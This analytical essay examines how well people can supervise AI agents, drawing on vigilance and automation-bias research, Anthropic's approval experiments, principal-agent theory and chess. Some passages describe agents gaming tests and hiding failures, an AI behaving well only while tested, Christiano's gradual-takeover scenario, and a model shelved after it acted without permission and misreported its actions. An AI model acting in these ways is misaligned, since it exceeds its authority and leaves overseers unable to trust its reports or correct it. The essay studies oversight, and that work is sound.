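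If an agent goes ahead with an action without waiting for approval, the reviewer sees it only afterwards, perhaps half an hour later. That is fine for a draft email but useless for one that has already been sent. Stopping to wait is safer, but it leaves agents idle, and someone who runs ten of them will be tempted to let them proceed without an answer.

The reviewer can also be tempted to hurry. If she cuts each review from 5 minutes to 3, the average time from request to answer with five agents falls from 30 minutes to 6. Anyone who measures only delay would see a huge improvement in supervision, even if the reviewer now misses more of the agents' mistakes.

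### What people manage in practice

Practitioners' figures for AI agents mostly lie between two and ten. In a Financial Times column republished by The Irish Times, Brian Elliott says he keeps to two or three and has heard people say engineers should run 10 at once. On a busy day Danjou has between five and twenty agents working on tasks such as marketing copy and personnel policy, though he can manage only about half a dozen. Beyond that, he forgets what an agent was doing and approves sales emails he hasn't really read. These are anecdotes from people who chose to talk about their agents, and neither man reports how long his agents work unattended or how carefully he checks them. The figures are consistent with the formulas, as almost any small number would be.

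Long and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, interviewed 14 experienced users of parallel coding agents at their own organisation. Most ran two to four sessions at once, and eight said they usually ran three. The most each person had ever run was generally between three and eight, though one had handed small, isolated problems to 20 sessions in the cloud. That exception makes sense because such problems need little context and the agents working on them rarely need attention.

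The researchers then tested whether better tools could help one person supervise more agents. Sixteen developers each worked on two small software projects, with 20 minutes and six tasks per project. For one project they had a planning tool, a log of what each agent had done and a dashboard that showed which agents required their input. For the other they had only the ordinary coding assistant. With the extra tools, they completed 63% more tasks per minute and ran about one more agent at their busiest moment. The gain might have been larger with more tasks, since 14 of the 16 developers finished all six.

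The result is less encouraging for supervision. The developers did not feel significantly more in control with the new tools, or significantly better at redirecting an agent. They also did not have to review or merge any code, so the experiment measured how many agents people could keep busy while skipping much of a supervisor's work, over 20 minutes, which was too short for anyone to get tired. The developers would probably have run fewer agents in both conditions if they had also had to review the code.

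*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers a much longer period at a software company, using records for 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests each of them merged. A pull request is a proposed change to the company's code, which colleagues can review before it takes effect. In April 2026 the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests, 2.09 times the monthly average in early 2025. To isolate the effect of AI, the researchers compared developers with colleagues in the same month, and they attributed about a 1.5-fold increase to AI.

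The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold because the company also had more active developers, but the number of people reviewing grew only 1.5-fold, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. If the percentages and the total start from roughly the same period, the number of pull requests that no human reviewed grew about ninefold, since the unreviewed share rose from 11% to 32% while the total tripled.

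Quality did not visibly suffer. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it drifted down from 91% to 85%. The company may have been reviewing more than it needed to, or there may have been extra faults that nobody had found yet. Reversals show only the mistakes that somebody noticed and chose to undo, and He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and whether the code stays easy to maintain.

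The study covers one enthusiastic company that did not assign AI tools at random. It does not count how many agents each developer ran, so it gives no figure for fan-out. When output outgrew the available reviewers, the company kept the output and let human review thin out. AI-written changes were larger, with a median of 66 lines against 41, and after adjusting for size they still took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging. Some of that extra time may have been spent waiting rather than reading, but the study gives no sign that AI-written work needed less review.

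### Checking a sample

People who cannot check every action can check a random sample. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and each takes 3 minutes to check. Checking them all would take 50 hours a day, which is more than eight reviewers could do at six hours each. Checking 1% would take half an hour, so one reviewer could cover 12 such agents in six hours.

How much this protects the owner depends on whether the agent repeats its mistakes. If each action has a 1% chance of being checked, and the checks are perfect, then the probability of noticing a fault that occurs n times is

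1 − 0.99^n

If a reviewer checks a random 1% of orders and an agent adds the same unnecessary delivery charge to 100 orders, she has a 63% chance of noticing at least once. With 300 bad orders, the chance rises to 95%. On average, 99 bad orders go by before the first one she sees. This is a good way to supervise if each charge is $4 and the supplier gives refunds. It also works for a hundred copies of the same agent that each make the mistake once, provided that the reviewer samples from all of them and realises that they share the fault. In practice reviewers miss things, and if she recognised only half of the faults she looked at, the 63% would fall to 39%.

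A fault that happens once has a 1% chance of being in the sample. If an agent sends $80,000 to a fraudster, the reviewer will almost certainly not see the transfer, and even if they do, the money may already be gone. Checking half of all actions would take 25 hours of work a day and still miss such a transfer half the time. Random sampling after the event suits small, repeated faults that the firm can undo, but it is close to useless against a single irreversible one.

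The natural remedy is to approve irreversible actions in advance and check only a sample of the rest afterwards. In Anthropic's sample of its customers' agents, only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, the reviewer could approve all eight of an agent's irreversible actions and check 1% of the others in a little under an hour a day. She could then supervise six agents, compared with 12 if she relied on sampling alone. Agents in fields such as finance may need many more approvals, and each time the agent would either have to wait for her or go ahead without her.

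This only works if something sorts the actions correctly before they happen. Foster uses the term "escalation policy" for the criteria that determine when an agent should pause and ask a human, and notes that agents may have to judge when to escalate. But an agent that misclassifies a transfer as routine won't ask about it. A bank can avoid relying on the agent's judgement by holding every transfer above $1,000, but it will then hold a lot of harmless transfers and let a $900 mistake through.

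## How reliably people catch an agent's mistakes

A reviewer can look at a mistaken action while there is still time to stop it, and approve it anyway. Any estimate of how many agents she can supervise therefore depends on how often she recognises the mistakes she looks at. Psychologists began measuring this long before AI agents existed, by studying people who watched radar screens and instrument panels.

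Bainbridge (1983) observed in *Ironies of Automation* that designers of industrial plants automate what they can and leave the rest to human operators. In practice, operators watch the machine and take over when it fails, and automation makes them worse at both. Operators who only watch get out of practice, but they need more skill than usual when they take over, because something has probably already gone wrong. They also have to catch up on what the process is doing. Operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but an operator who has to react quickly to an alarm doesn't have that time.

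As a machine improves, its operators step in less often, so they are less prepared when they have to. Bainbridge also reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, which later operators would not have. Similarly, a shopkeeper who did her own buying for ten years before she got an agent knows which wholesaler sends incomplete orders before Christmas, but a manager who has only ever supervised the agent may not.

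### Watching and deferring

Bainbridge's paper is a short argument based on other people's studies. One of the oldest concerned vigilance, the ability to keep paying attention when little happens. During the Second World War, British radar observers on long flights over the Bay of Biscay missed more submarines the longer they watched, although they were well trained and motivated. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. He had people watch a pointer that moved round a clock face in single steps and report the occasional double step. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter published by the US National Academies, accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour, then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session.

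According to the chapter, the observers may have become more reluctant to report signals rather than less able to see them. People can miss a signal because they can't tell it from the background, or because they want more evidence before they report one. Psychologists separate the two causes by counting false alarms as well as correct detections. In many vigilance studies both decline together, which suggests growing reluctance, perhaps because people have learnt how rare signals are. People seem to become worse at distinguishing signals mainly in very demanding tasks, for example when signals are faint or events come fast.

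A reviewer's reluctance to check carefully can even be sensible. Suppose one agent action in 1,000 is a mistake that would cost $2,000. Approving an action unread then costs $2 on average. If a careful check takes 3 minutes and the reviewer's time costs $60 an hour, each check costs $3, so she saves money by approving actions unread. If the rare mistake would cost $80,000, an unread approval costs $80 on average and she should check everything. But in both cases she sees 999 harmless requests for every bad one.

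A different problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output even when it is wrong. In *Automation*, Skitka describes an experiment on 80 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed buttons when a gauge went into the red or their simulated aircraft passed a point on a map. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended what to do. The researchers told these students that the gauges and map were always right and that the aid was sometimes wrong. The aid missed 6 of the 100 events, and in 6 other cases its recommendation contradicted the instruments.

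The aid raised students' average performance but made them much worse at catching its failures. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the 6 events it did not announce (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of its 6 wrong recommendations (65%), and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. They still gave more correct responses overall, 88.7 out of 100 against 83.7, because they responded to more of the events that the aid announced correctly.

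On average, the students estimated the aid's reliability at about 82%, when it was really 94%, so blind faith does not explain these errors. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds. This is only a correlation, but it fits how people talk about delegating work.

Experts can also act on a computer's mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports related trials in which pilots flew a simulated route from Los Angeles to San Francisco and got a false engine-fire message. The researchers had reminded them of five other indicators of a fire. Virtually all the pilots shut down the engine, then said on a questionnaire that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Staff asked how carefully they check an agent's work could easily describe more care than they take.

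### One dangerous command among many

Someone approving an AI agent's actions can often take as long as she likes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on people in that position. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work with Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew that they were in a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

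The testers rejected the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Anthropic's automated check, which decides whether to block each action before the agent takes it, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that a person approved, and people rejected only 6 that it allowed. The rest follows by subtraction:

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
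| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both the check and a tester's approval would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than the check alone. The testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands the check allowed if they had caught the same share of these as of all commands. A person who saw only a few doubtful cases might do better, since these testers had to find the bad command among many ordinary ones.

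The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like approval fatigue, in which people become less careful as they approve many actions in a row. But the late group could also contain more careless people, because testers who click through without reading may reach the fiftieth prompt sooner. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized the position of the dangerous prompt. Even the early rate is alarmingly low, and fatigue from many prompts cannot explain it.

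Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results to explain why it was replacing most approval prompts with the automated check. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if the agent deleted a file, which probably made them less careful than an owner would be. Knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. The experiment also tested only obviously dangerous commands, which Anthropic designed the check to block. People might do better relative to the check on orders that are foolish but not dangerous, such as one for goods the shop can't sell.

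Anthropic also does not report how many harmless commands people and the check each stopped in the same sessions. Without those figures, we can't tell how well either distinguishes dangerous commands from harmless ones, since a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

The company also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for their riskier work. The percentages also describe only flagged sessions, and the safety systems may flag the two kinds at different rates. Still, the result agrees with the experiment,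 and these users did have something to lose.

If reviewers typically caught only 13.6% of the faults in the work they checked, checking a sample would offer much less protection. A reviewer who checks 1% of an agent's orders would have about a 13% chance of noticing a fault that occurs 100 times, compared with 63% if her checks were perfect. Most firms would do better with a familiar fault and a reviewer who knew the business, but few have measured how much better.

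### Fewer and larger questions

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Someone who read every prompt carefully would also approve nearly all of them if nearly all were safe, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point turned off permission checks or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

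When Claude Code presents a plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time, compared with 3% for single permission requests. This suggests that people would supervise agents better, and with less effort, if they were asked fewer and larger questions. A shopkeeper, for example, might pay more attention to an agent's proposal for the whole summer season than to its fortieth order of the day.

But rejection rates do not measure how many mistakes people catch, and a plan simply contains more to object to. Suppose that a user would reject any single step with a probability of 3%, and that her objections to different steps are independent. She would then reject a plan of n steps with probability

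1 − 0.97^n

which reaches 39% at about 16 steps. A user who read plans no more carefully than prompts could produce exactly the gap that Anthropic found.

Plans and commands also differ in other ways. A plan usually arrives soon after the user has written the request, when she still remembers what she wanted. Rejecting a plan may just be a way of asking for a second draft, whereas rejecting a command interrupts work in progress. People who ask for plans may be more careful than people who don't. And most users can judge whether a plan fits their purpose, while a shell command may mean little to them. If the explanation is that careful people ask for plans, showing plans to everyone else will achieve little, but if it is that plans are easier to judge, showing them could help a lot. An experimenter could test this by putting the same fault into a plan for some users and into a single approval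 prompt for others.

A good plan also does not guarantee that the agent will follow it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers trusted an agent's plan to show what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. In Passi and Singh's fieldwork at a computational biology laboratory, the agent that let one fruit fly stand for the whole group had a good assignment but made its mistake while carrying it out. A reviewer who had approved only the plan would not have checked that work.

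The laboratory's lead researcher described a subtler error. In one task, the agent had to label whether a fly's leg was on the ground or swinging at each moment of a video. It had to calculate the leg's speed from its position, smooth out the noise, apply a cut-off, and keep only the periods when the fly was walking, which were listed in a second file. Some programming languages number the first frame 0 and others number it 1. If the agent mixes the two, every label shifts by one frame, but the code still runs without an error and the graph looks plausible.

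The researcher had a quick test for bigger mistakes, which was to look at a graph of the fly's left and right leg movements. The legs alternate when a fly walks, so one line should rise as the other falls. If the lines don't alternate, something went wrong before the agent labelled anything. A biologist can see this at a glance, but the test would miss labels that were one frame out, because the lines would still alternate.

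These cases come from one team and don't show how often people miss errors. The team tested agents on prepared tasks and reviewed the records afterwards, rather than supervising the agents live. Its researchers had the expertise and time to look for faults, and doing so was their job, yet they at first accepted the single-fly result. A busy manager would have been much less likely to find the mistake.

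The same team debated whether to prevent such errors by spelling out the method in advance. In one small experiment, the agent did a little worse with a short prompt, which left it to work out the method itself. But a long prompt cost more to run, and at some point a supervisor who writes out every step has done most of the work she wanted to delegate.

### Whether supervising wears down the supervisor

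Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, saying that "oversight degrades the overseer". To catch an agent's mistakes, people need to know the work, follow what the agent is doing and think critically about it. They keep these abilities by using them, and they use them less as they hand more of the work to agents. Someone who learns a job with an agent from the start may never acquire them. As agents improve, people also have fewer reasons to intervene, so they are less prepared when they must.

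Developers often use people's approval to train or evaluate AI systems. A tired supervisor approves whatever reads smoothly, so training on her approvals could reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. That would make the next supervisor's job harder.

Some parts of this argument have much stronger evidence than others. Experiments such as Skitka's show that people with an automated aid miss things they would otherwise notice. On loss of skill, Mitchell and colleagues cite an observational study suggesting that doctors who perform colonoscopies may get worse at it after working with AI. They also cite early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, and accounts by developers who say they feel distant from the code they have to review. This evidence comes from people who use AI, some of them for tasks quite unlike supervising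 an agent. The paper describes no study that measured how well the same supervisors caught agents' mistakes before and after months on the job.

The feedback loop is also an inference, and Mitchell and colleagues describe it as a potential loop. Agents do sometimes conceal their failures, but that does not show that they learn from ordinary approvals which failures their supervisors tend to miss.

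The slogan is also at least partly wrong about the cause. A shopkeeper who gave purchasing to an agent and never looked at it again would lose her feel for buying too, probably faster than if she supervised it. She would lose the skill because she no longer did the work. Supervising may wear out her attention within a day, but rest can restore it, whereas a lost skill comes back only with practice. Anthropic's drop from 17% to 5% is evidence about a single session, not about what happens over years.

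Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. They reply that using an agent is much more demanding, because a person has to authorise actions rather than judge a list of pages. That is a fair distinction, but it doesn't show that people can't learn the harder task. They also consider the objection that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree that these would help, but point out that people rarely study explanations in detail, and that a wrong explanation can make people more confident in a wrong action.

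### What helps

Mitchell and colleagues recommend deliberate friction, which makes the supervisor think before she can approve. The shopkeeper might have to write down how many umbrellas she would order before she sees the agent's figure. They cite research finding that such measures can reduce overreliance on AI, and early evidence that users dislike them.

Small measures to keep people checking seem to do very little. In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka added the word "Verify" to every recommendation from the computer aid for half of the participants. Neither this nor telling participants that they must check each recommendation made any difference to their errors. Some plants made operators write a log to keep them alert, but Bainbridge observed that people could write down the numbers without noticing what they were. An extra box to tick on an approval screen is unlikely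 to help much more. Requiring people to work out their own answer first should make inattention harder, but it takes time. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which a computer aid made performance worse, because operators made the decisions themselves anyway and then had to check the computer.

In Skitka's experiment, pairs of students made about as many errors as individuals, which suggests that a firm cannot halve its missed errors by adding a second reviewer. But the second student in each pair had arithmetic to do at the same time, so a colleague with nothing else to do might still help.

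Teaching some of the students about automation bias worked better. They learnt about the two kinds of error that people make and how to avoid them, and then followed an average of 2.59 of 6 wrong recommendations (43%), against 3.84 with ordinary training. But they missed just as many unannounced events as everyone else. The test came straight after the lesson, so it doesn't show how long the benefit lasts.

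Bainbridge proposed that operators counter the slower loss of skill by running the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or by practising on a simulator. Mitchell and colleagues likewise want supervisors to do the underlying task regularly without AI. The shopkeeper, for example, could do her own ordering every Monday. This practice costs far more in a firm that has already reorganised around its agents than in a shop, and a competitor that skips it will look more efficient until something goes wrong. Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators get so little practice on the job.

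Rotation and breaks help restore tired attention. In Mackworth's clock test, a break after the first half hour returned people's performance to its original level. But supervisors who swap agents every half hour have to find out what each agent has been doing. If that takes 15 minutes, they spend half their time catching up. Short shifts therefore suit simple, separate approvals better than a long project in which each decision depends on earlier ones.

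A firm can also plant known errors among an agent's requests and see whether the supervisor catches them. Airports already test baggage screeners this way, by inserting images of threats into X-rays of luggage. The practice may improve attention as well as measure it. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people detect more signals when signals are frequent, and that people trained with frequent signals continue to do better when signals become rare. Some of this gain may come from people being more willing to raise the alarm, in which case supervisors will also stop more harmless requests.

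Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. Planting errors to test supervisors risks the same effect unless they learn immediately after each one that it was a test. The measured catch rates are also imprecise. If a supervisor catches 12 of 20 planted errors in a month, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%, so a firm would need many tests before ranking its staff. Mitchell and colleagues worry about using the tests for ranking because this is a form of workplace surveillance and people may learn to pass the tests instead of supervising well. A firm also can't plant errors it hasn't thought of.

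That last limit matters because noticing the unexpected is much of the reason to keep a person involved. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a reply to the tradition that Bainbridge started, objects that engineers treat variation in how people work as a liability to remove or control, and argues that few of their usual solutions would work without people's ability to adapt. Experiments with a fixed set of errors are bound to underestimate that ability, because they measure whether a person catches the planted errors and don't count other things she might question, such as why the shop is selling umbrellas at all.

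Experienced users may already be adapting by paying attention more selectively. In Anthropic's earlier study of Claude Code, they approved fewer actions one by one and interrupted the agent more often. If they have learnt where it tends to go wrong, they may catch more with less reading. They may also have grown comfortable with an agent that usually gets things right, as Skitka's students did within about an hour. Planting the same errors in the work of new and experienced users would help distinguish these explanations, provided both groups were working on projects they cared about.

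## Supervising a planner that plans better than its supervisor

The testers who approved a dangerous command in Anthropic's experiment could have recognised it if they had read it carefully. A supervisor whose agent plans much better than she does has a different problem, because even careful reading may not tell her whether a plan is good. The argument that she can't supervise such an agent has two premises and a conclusion:

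1. To supervise a plan, a person has to judge its consequences.
2. A much better planner foresees consequences that its supervisor cannot.
3. So the supervisor cannot judge the better planner's plans.

Carlsmith defends something close to the second premise. A system that plans much better than people may consider options no human would think of and understand physical and social dynamics that humans don't. He adds that looking inside the system might not solve the problem, since engineers could know how its parts work and still fail to predict what it will do.

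The second premise is nearly true by definition, because planning better mostly means foreseeing more consequences. But it means only that the supervisor misses some of them. The shopkeeper's agent may have far more information than she does about wholesale prices and the weather, but none about her plan to retire in the spring. If it proposes a three-year lease on a second freezer, she is right to refuse, even if the lease would be good for a shop that was staying open.

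The first premise is ambiguous. If supervising a plan requires judging every consequence, then no one has ever supervised a plan. If it requires judging only the consequences that matter, a supervisor may be able to do that without having foreseen them herself. The argument therefore also has to assume that people can judge only what they could have worked out unaided, and this assumption is its weakest part.

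### Checking a plan instead of making one

Suppose the agent also plans the shop's delivery round, a round trip with 20 stops, one of which is the shop. From the shop, the van can go to any of 19 customers, then to any of the remaining 18, and so on. Each round trip is equally long in both directions, so the number of different ones is

19! / 2 ≈ 6 × 10^16

A computer that tried a billion routes per second would need nearly two years to try them all. To check the agent's route, the shopkeeper only has to confirm that it includes every stop and add up 20 distances. If she has allowed 120 km and the total is 108 km, she knows the route is within her limit, even if she has no idea how the agent found it.

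She can't tell so easily whether 108 km is the shortest possible. Some algorithms find the shortest route through 20 stops without trying every route, but using one would mean trusting a second planner. She can still calculate by hand a limit on how much shorter another route could be. Every stop has one leg leading in and one leading out, so a round trip can't be shorter than half the sum of the distances from each stop to its two nearest neighbours. If that comes to 100 km, no route can be more than 8 km shorter than the agent's. A good planner could supply this sort of argument along with its plan, and the shopkeeper could check it even though she would never have found the route.

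Mathematics is the field where people can most easily check an AI's work. In September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced a proof for the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Ethan Mollick, who teaches management, reports in an October 2026 issue of his newsletter, One Useful Thing, that thousands of agents exchanged about 2.7 million messages in 88 hours, or between eight and nine per second. Nobody could have supervised that conversation as it happened, but mathematicians can still judge the result by checking the proof itself. They had not formally accepted it when Mollick wrote.

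Few business plans come with a proof, and a check covers only the stated requirements. The van can stay within the shopkeeper's 120 km limit and still pass the primary school at 8:45 a.m. or deliver the frozen fish last. She can add a rule when she notices a problem, but a better planner also searches more of the routes her rules allow, which may include ones with problems she hasn't noticed.

For example, suppose that one route in 1,000 cuts through a hospital's ambulance entrance, which nobody thought to forbid, and that this makes it shorter than any route that doesn't. A planner that compares n routes picked at random will come across at least one of these shortcuts with probability

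1 − 0.999^n

A planner that compares 100 routes has about a 10% chance of finding a shortcut that blocks the ambulances, and one that compares 10,000 has a chance of over 99.99%. Either planner will choose the shortcut if it finds one, because it is shorter. The stronger planner therefore blocks the ambulances almost every time, and its routes pass the shopkeeper's check by a wider margin than the weaker planner's.

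This happens only if the harm improves the plan's score. If the ambulance entrance didn't affect the distance, the chosen route would use it about one time in 1,000, however many routes the planner compared. But harms that save somebody time or money are common, and a better search will find them.

A better planner may also be better at guessing what its owner left unsaid. Mollick reports that one of his personal agents noticed a wrong project number in an email he had sent his town about a permit, and drafted a correction. He isn't sure how the agent spotted the mistake. An agent with that much common sense would presumably know about ambulance entrances. But an agent can know what its owner would mind and still give it no weight. And if she relies on the agent to fill the gaps in her instructions, she is no longer checking that part of the plan. Other AI systems could help her look for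 harms she didn't list, if she can trust them.

### Judging by results

The shopkeeper could also ignore the plan and check whether the shop is making money. This worked for Anthropic's first shop, which lost money within a month, so people could see that something was wrong without following the agent's reasoning about metal cubes.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that Anthropic tried again with newer models, better tools and a second agent acting as chief executive. The business did much better in Anthropic's own offices, but when the same system ran a machine at the Wall Street Journal, it lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Its good results in Anthropic's offices were a poor guide to how it would perform with different customers.

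Those results at least came quickly. Suppose instead that the shop's monthly profit varies with a standard deviation of $2,000 for reasons that have nothing to do with the agent, and that the agent's purchasing plan earns an average of $500 a month less than the shopkeeper used to make. To distinguish this from bad luck, she might want the average loss to be twice its standard error, which after n months is 2,000/√n. That requires

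500 = 2 × 2,000 / √n, so n = 64

She would have to wait more than five years, and would probably have replaced the agent several times by then. A chain with 64 similar shops could find out in a month, so large firms that run many copies of an agent can learn from results much faster than small ones. But this works only for decisions that many shops make at once, and a government can't try 64 energy policies and keep the best.

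Results are also of little use if they arrive when nobody can change course. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described an extreme case on the podcast AXRP (2021), in which people have delegated the world's work to 100 billion AI "employees". People might see that things were going badly but have no other way to get the work done, and the system they had built could stop them from going back. This would take far more delegation than exists today, but a firm that has dismissed its buyers and lost touch with its old suppliers has a smaller version of the same problem.

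The remaining difficulty is that an agent can improve a measured result without improving what the measure stands for. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) contrasts easily measured goals, such as reducing reported crime, with similar goals that are harder to measure, such as preventing crime. A system can pursue the easily measured goals by trying many strategies and keeping whichever improves the number. Trial and error works badly for the harder ones, because somebody has to understand why an action would do good. Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap between how well the two kinds of goal are pursued. In one of his examples, an investor owns shares in increasingly profitable companies and wants to use the money to change the world, but her advisers eventually manipulate her into thinking that she has had an impact.

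People will notice some of this and choose better measures. *What failure looks like* allows for that, but predicts that repairing the measures will become too complicated for human reasoning, so people will hand the job to systems that also learn by trial and error. This is a scenario without supporting data, and the post gives little reason why better AI wouldn't also make hard things easier to measure. A lot probably depends on who does the measuring. If the shopkeeper rewards her agent for good reviews, it can improve the stock or offer discounts for five-star reviews. Her bank balance is harder to fake because the bank calculates it, although the agent could still raise it this month by leaving the suppliers unpaid.

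AI models already game their tests, but in 2025 the text they wrote while working out what to do still revealed some of their plans. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had software review the written reasoning of GPT-5, an OpenAI model. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says this review detected many cases of cheating, but METR expected that extending the method to more capable models would take considerable work.

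### Directing people who know more

Shareholders, patients and government ministers all direct people who know more than they do. Economists study such relationships with principal-agent theory. A principal delegates work to an agent, in this case usually a person, who has interests of their own and whose knowledge or effort the principal can't fully observe. She doesn't try to learn everything the agent knows. Instead, she arranges pay, monitoring and penalties so that the agent does best by serving her. In the simplest version, an agent who cares only about money will stay honest if

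chance of detection × penalty > gain from cheating

Carlsmith gives the example of Bob, a contractor who wants money for himself and works for a client who also wants money. The client pays Bob, keeps him away from the company's bank account and relies on the law to discourage theft. Suppose Bob could steal $10,000 but would lose $100,000 in fines and future work if the client found out. On average, he would lose money by stealing as long as the chance of detection is above 10%. If he gets better at covering his tracks and the chance drops to 5%, the same penalty no longer deters him, even though he is no greedier than before. If he also learns to hack, he may have access to the account without the client knowing.

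Supervisors of human experts can rely on second opinions as well as penalties. A patient who doubts her surgeon can ask another surgeon, who understands the operation just as well. Supervisors of an AI agent can also get a second opinion from a person, as long as some people plan as well as the agent does. Once nobody does, only another AI system could give a second opinion of that quality, and a second copy of the same model would probably miss the same problems.

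Reputation helps people judge AI systems, though less than it helps them judge surgeons. AI companies have reputations to lose, and customers can compare their products. But a surgeon's record is informative partly because she has little reason to operate differently when she is being evaluated. Carlsmith points out that an AI system with aims of its own could have a reason to behave well during testing, in which case a clean record would be weaker evidence of how it behaves afterwards.

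The law can't imprison an AI agent, or fine one that owns nothing, but it can hold the company that runs the agent liable. Liability gives the company a strong reason to keep the agent under control. That helps if the company was being careless, but not much if its staff can't judge the agent's plans either.

Human experts also work at roughly the same speed as the people they answer to. A board of directors that meets every three months can keep control of a chief executive partly because she can do only three months of work between meetings. An agent that works ten times as fast could do two and a half years of her work in that time.

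In some ways AI agents are easier to direct than people. Developers can put an agent through the same crisis a thousand times and read a complete record of its conversations, which a minister can't do with an official. They can also retrain the agent if they dislike what they find. Mollick adds in One Useful Thing that AI agents don't seek promotion or protect their turf, so firms may not need many of the controls they use on employees. He sees the conflict of interest moving to the relationship between a group of agents and the people it works for. His example is GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that OpenAI shelved because it acted without permission in testing and misreported what it had done. An agent's false reports are especially damaging because every penalty depends on somebody finding out what happened, though in this case OpenAI found out before it released the model.

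The comparison with human experts is limited because most patients don't supervise their surgeons. A patient decides whether to have the operation and can choose another hospital next time, but she can't stop the operation once she is under anaesthetic. The anaesthetist, the nurses and the hospital's other surgeons supervise the surgeon, and they understand surgery. This example shows that people can set goals for experts who know more than they do if other experts keep watch. An AI agent that planned better than every human would have no human peers to supervise it.

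### Whether a weaker partner still adds anything

People may be able to contribute to a plan even if they can't judge all of it. Chess players have more experience than almost anyone of working with machines that plan better than they do. In 1998 the world champion, Garry Kasparov, played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both could consult computers. Kasparov had won 4–0 without computers a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3, so the computers seem to have removed much of his advantage. In 2005 two American amateurs with three computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. The amateurs were unusually good at choosing which positions the programs should examine and at comparing the answers.

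For years afterwards, people cited that tournament as evidence that a weaker human partner can improve a strong machine. The programs have since become much stronger. A chess player rated d points below an opponent can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

points per game, counting a draw as half a point. The best programs are rated at least 700 points above the best humans, which would give the human less than 0.02 points per game. Programs earn their ratings mostly against one another, so the comparison is rough.

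A player that weak could still help if she overruled the program only when she was right. Suppose she and the program disagree on 100 moves, and she is right on 5 of them. If she can tell which 5, the team plays better than the program alone. If she can't tell and overrules the program on 20 moves, she will improve about one and spoil about 19. As the program gets stronger, she is right less often, and she probably also finds it harder to tell when she is right.

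In correspondence chess, players may use chess programs and take days over each move. At the top level, they now draw nearly all their games, which suggests that people rarely add enough to the program's play to win. But the draws are imperfect evidence, because both players have similar programs and perfect play by both sides probably leads to a draw.

Chess also differs from business because its rules define winning, so a chess program doesn't need a person to give it a goal. In business, the weaker planner may be the one who knows the goal best. A shopkeeper may plan badly, but she knows that she is retiring in the spring, which affects what she needs from a plan. The chess record is a reason to doubt that firms will keep people for their planning skill, but it has little bearing on whether a person should choose the goal.

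### How well AI systems plan now

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) proposed the time horizon, now the most widely used measure of AI planning. METR timed skilled people on a set of tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. This measures planning only indirectly, since a model can also fail a long task because it lacks some piece of knowledge. A model with an eight-hour horizon may take much less than eight hours to finish a task of that length.

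METR published its latest update on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measures models on abilities that matter for AI research, and its full title adds that these "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If that continued, it would reach a working month in a little over seven months.

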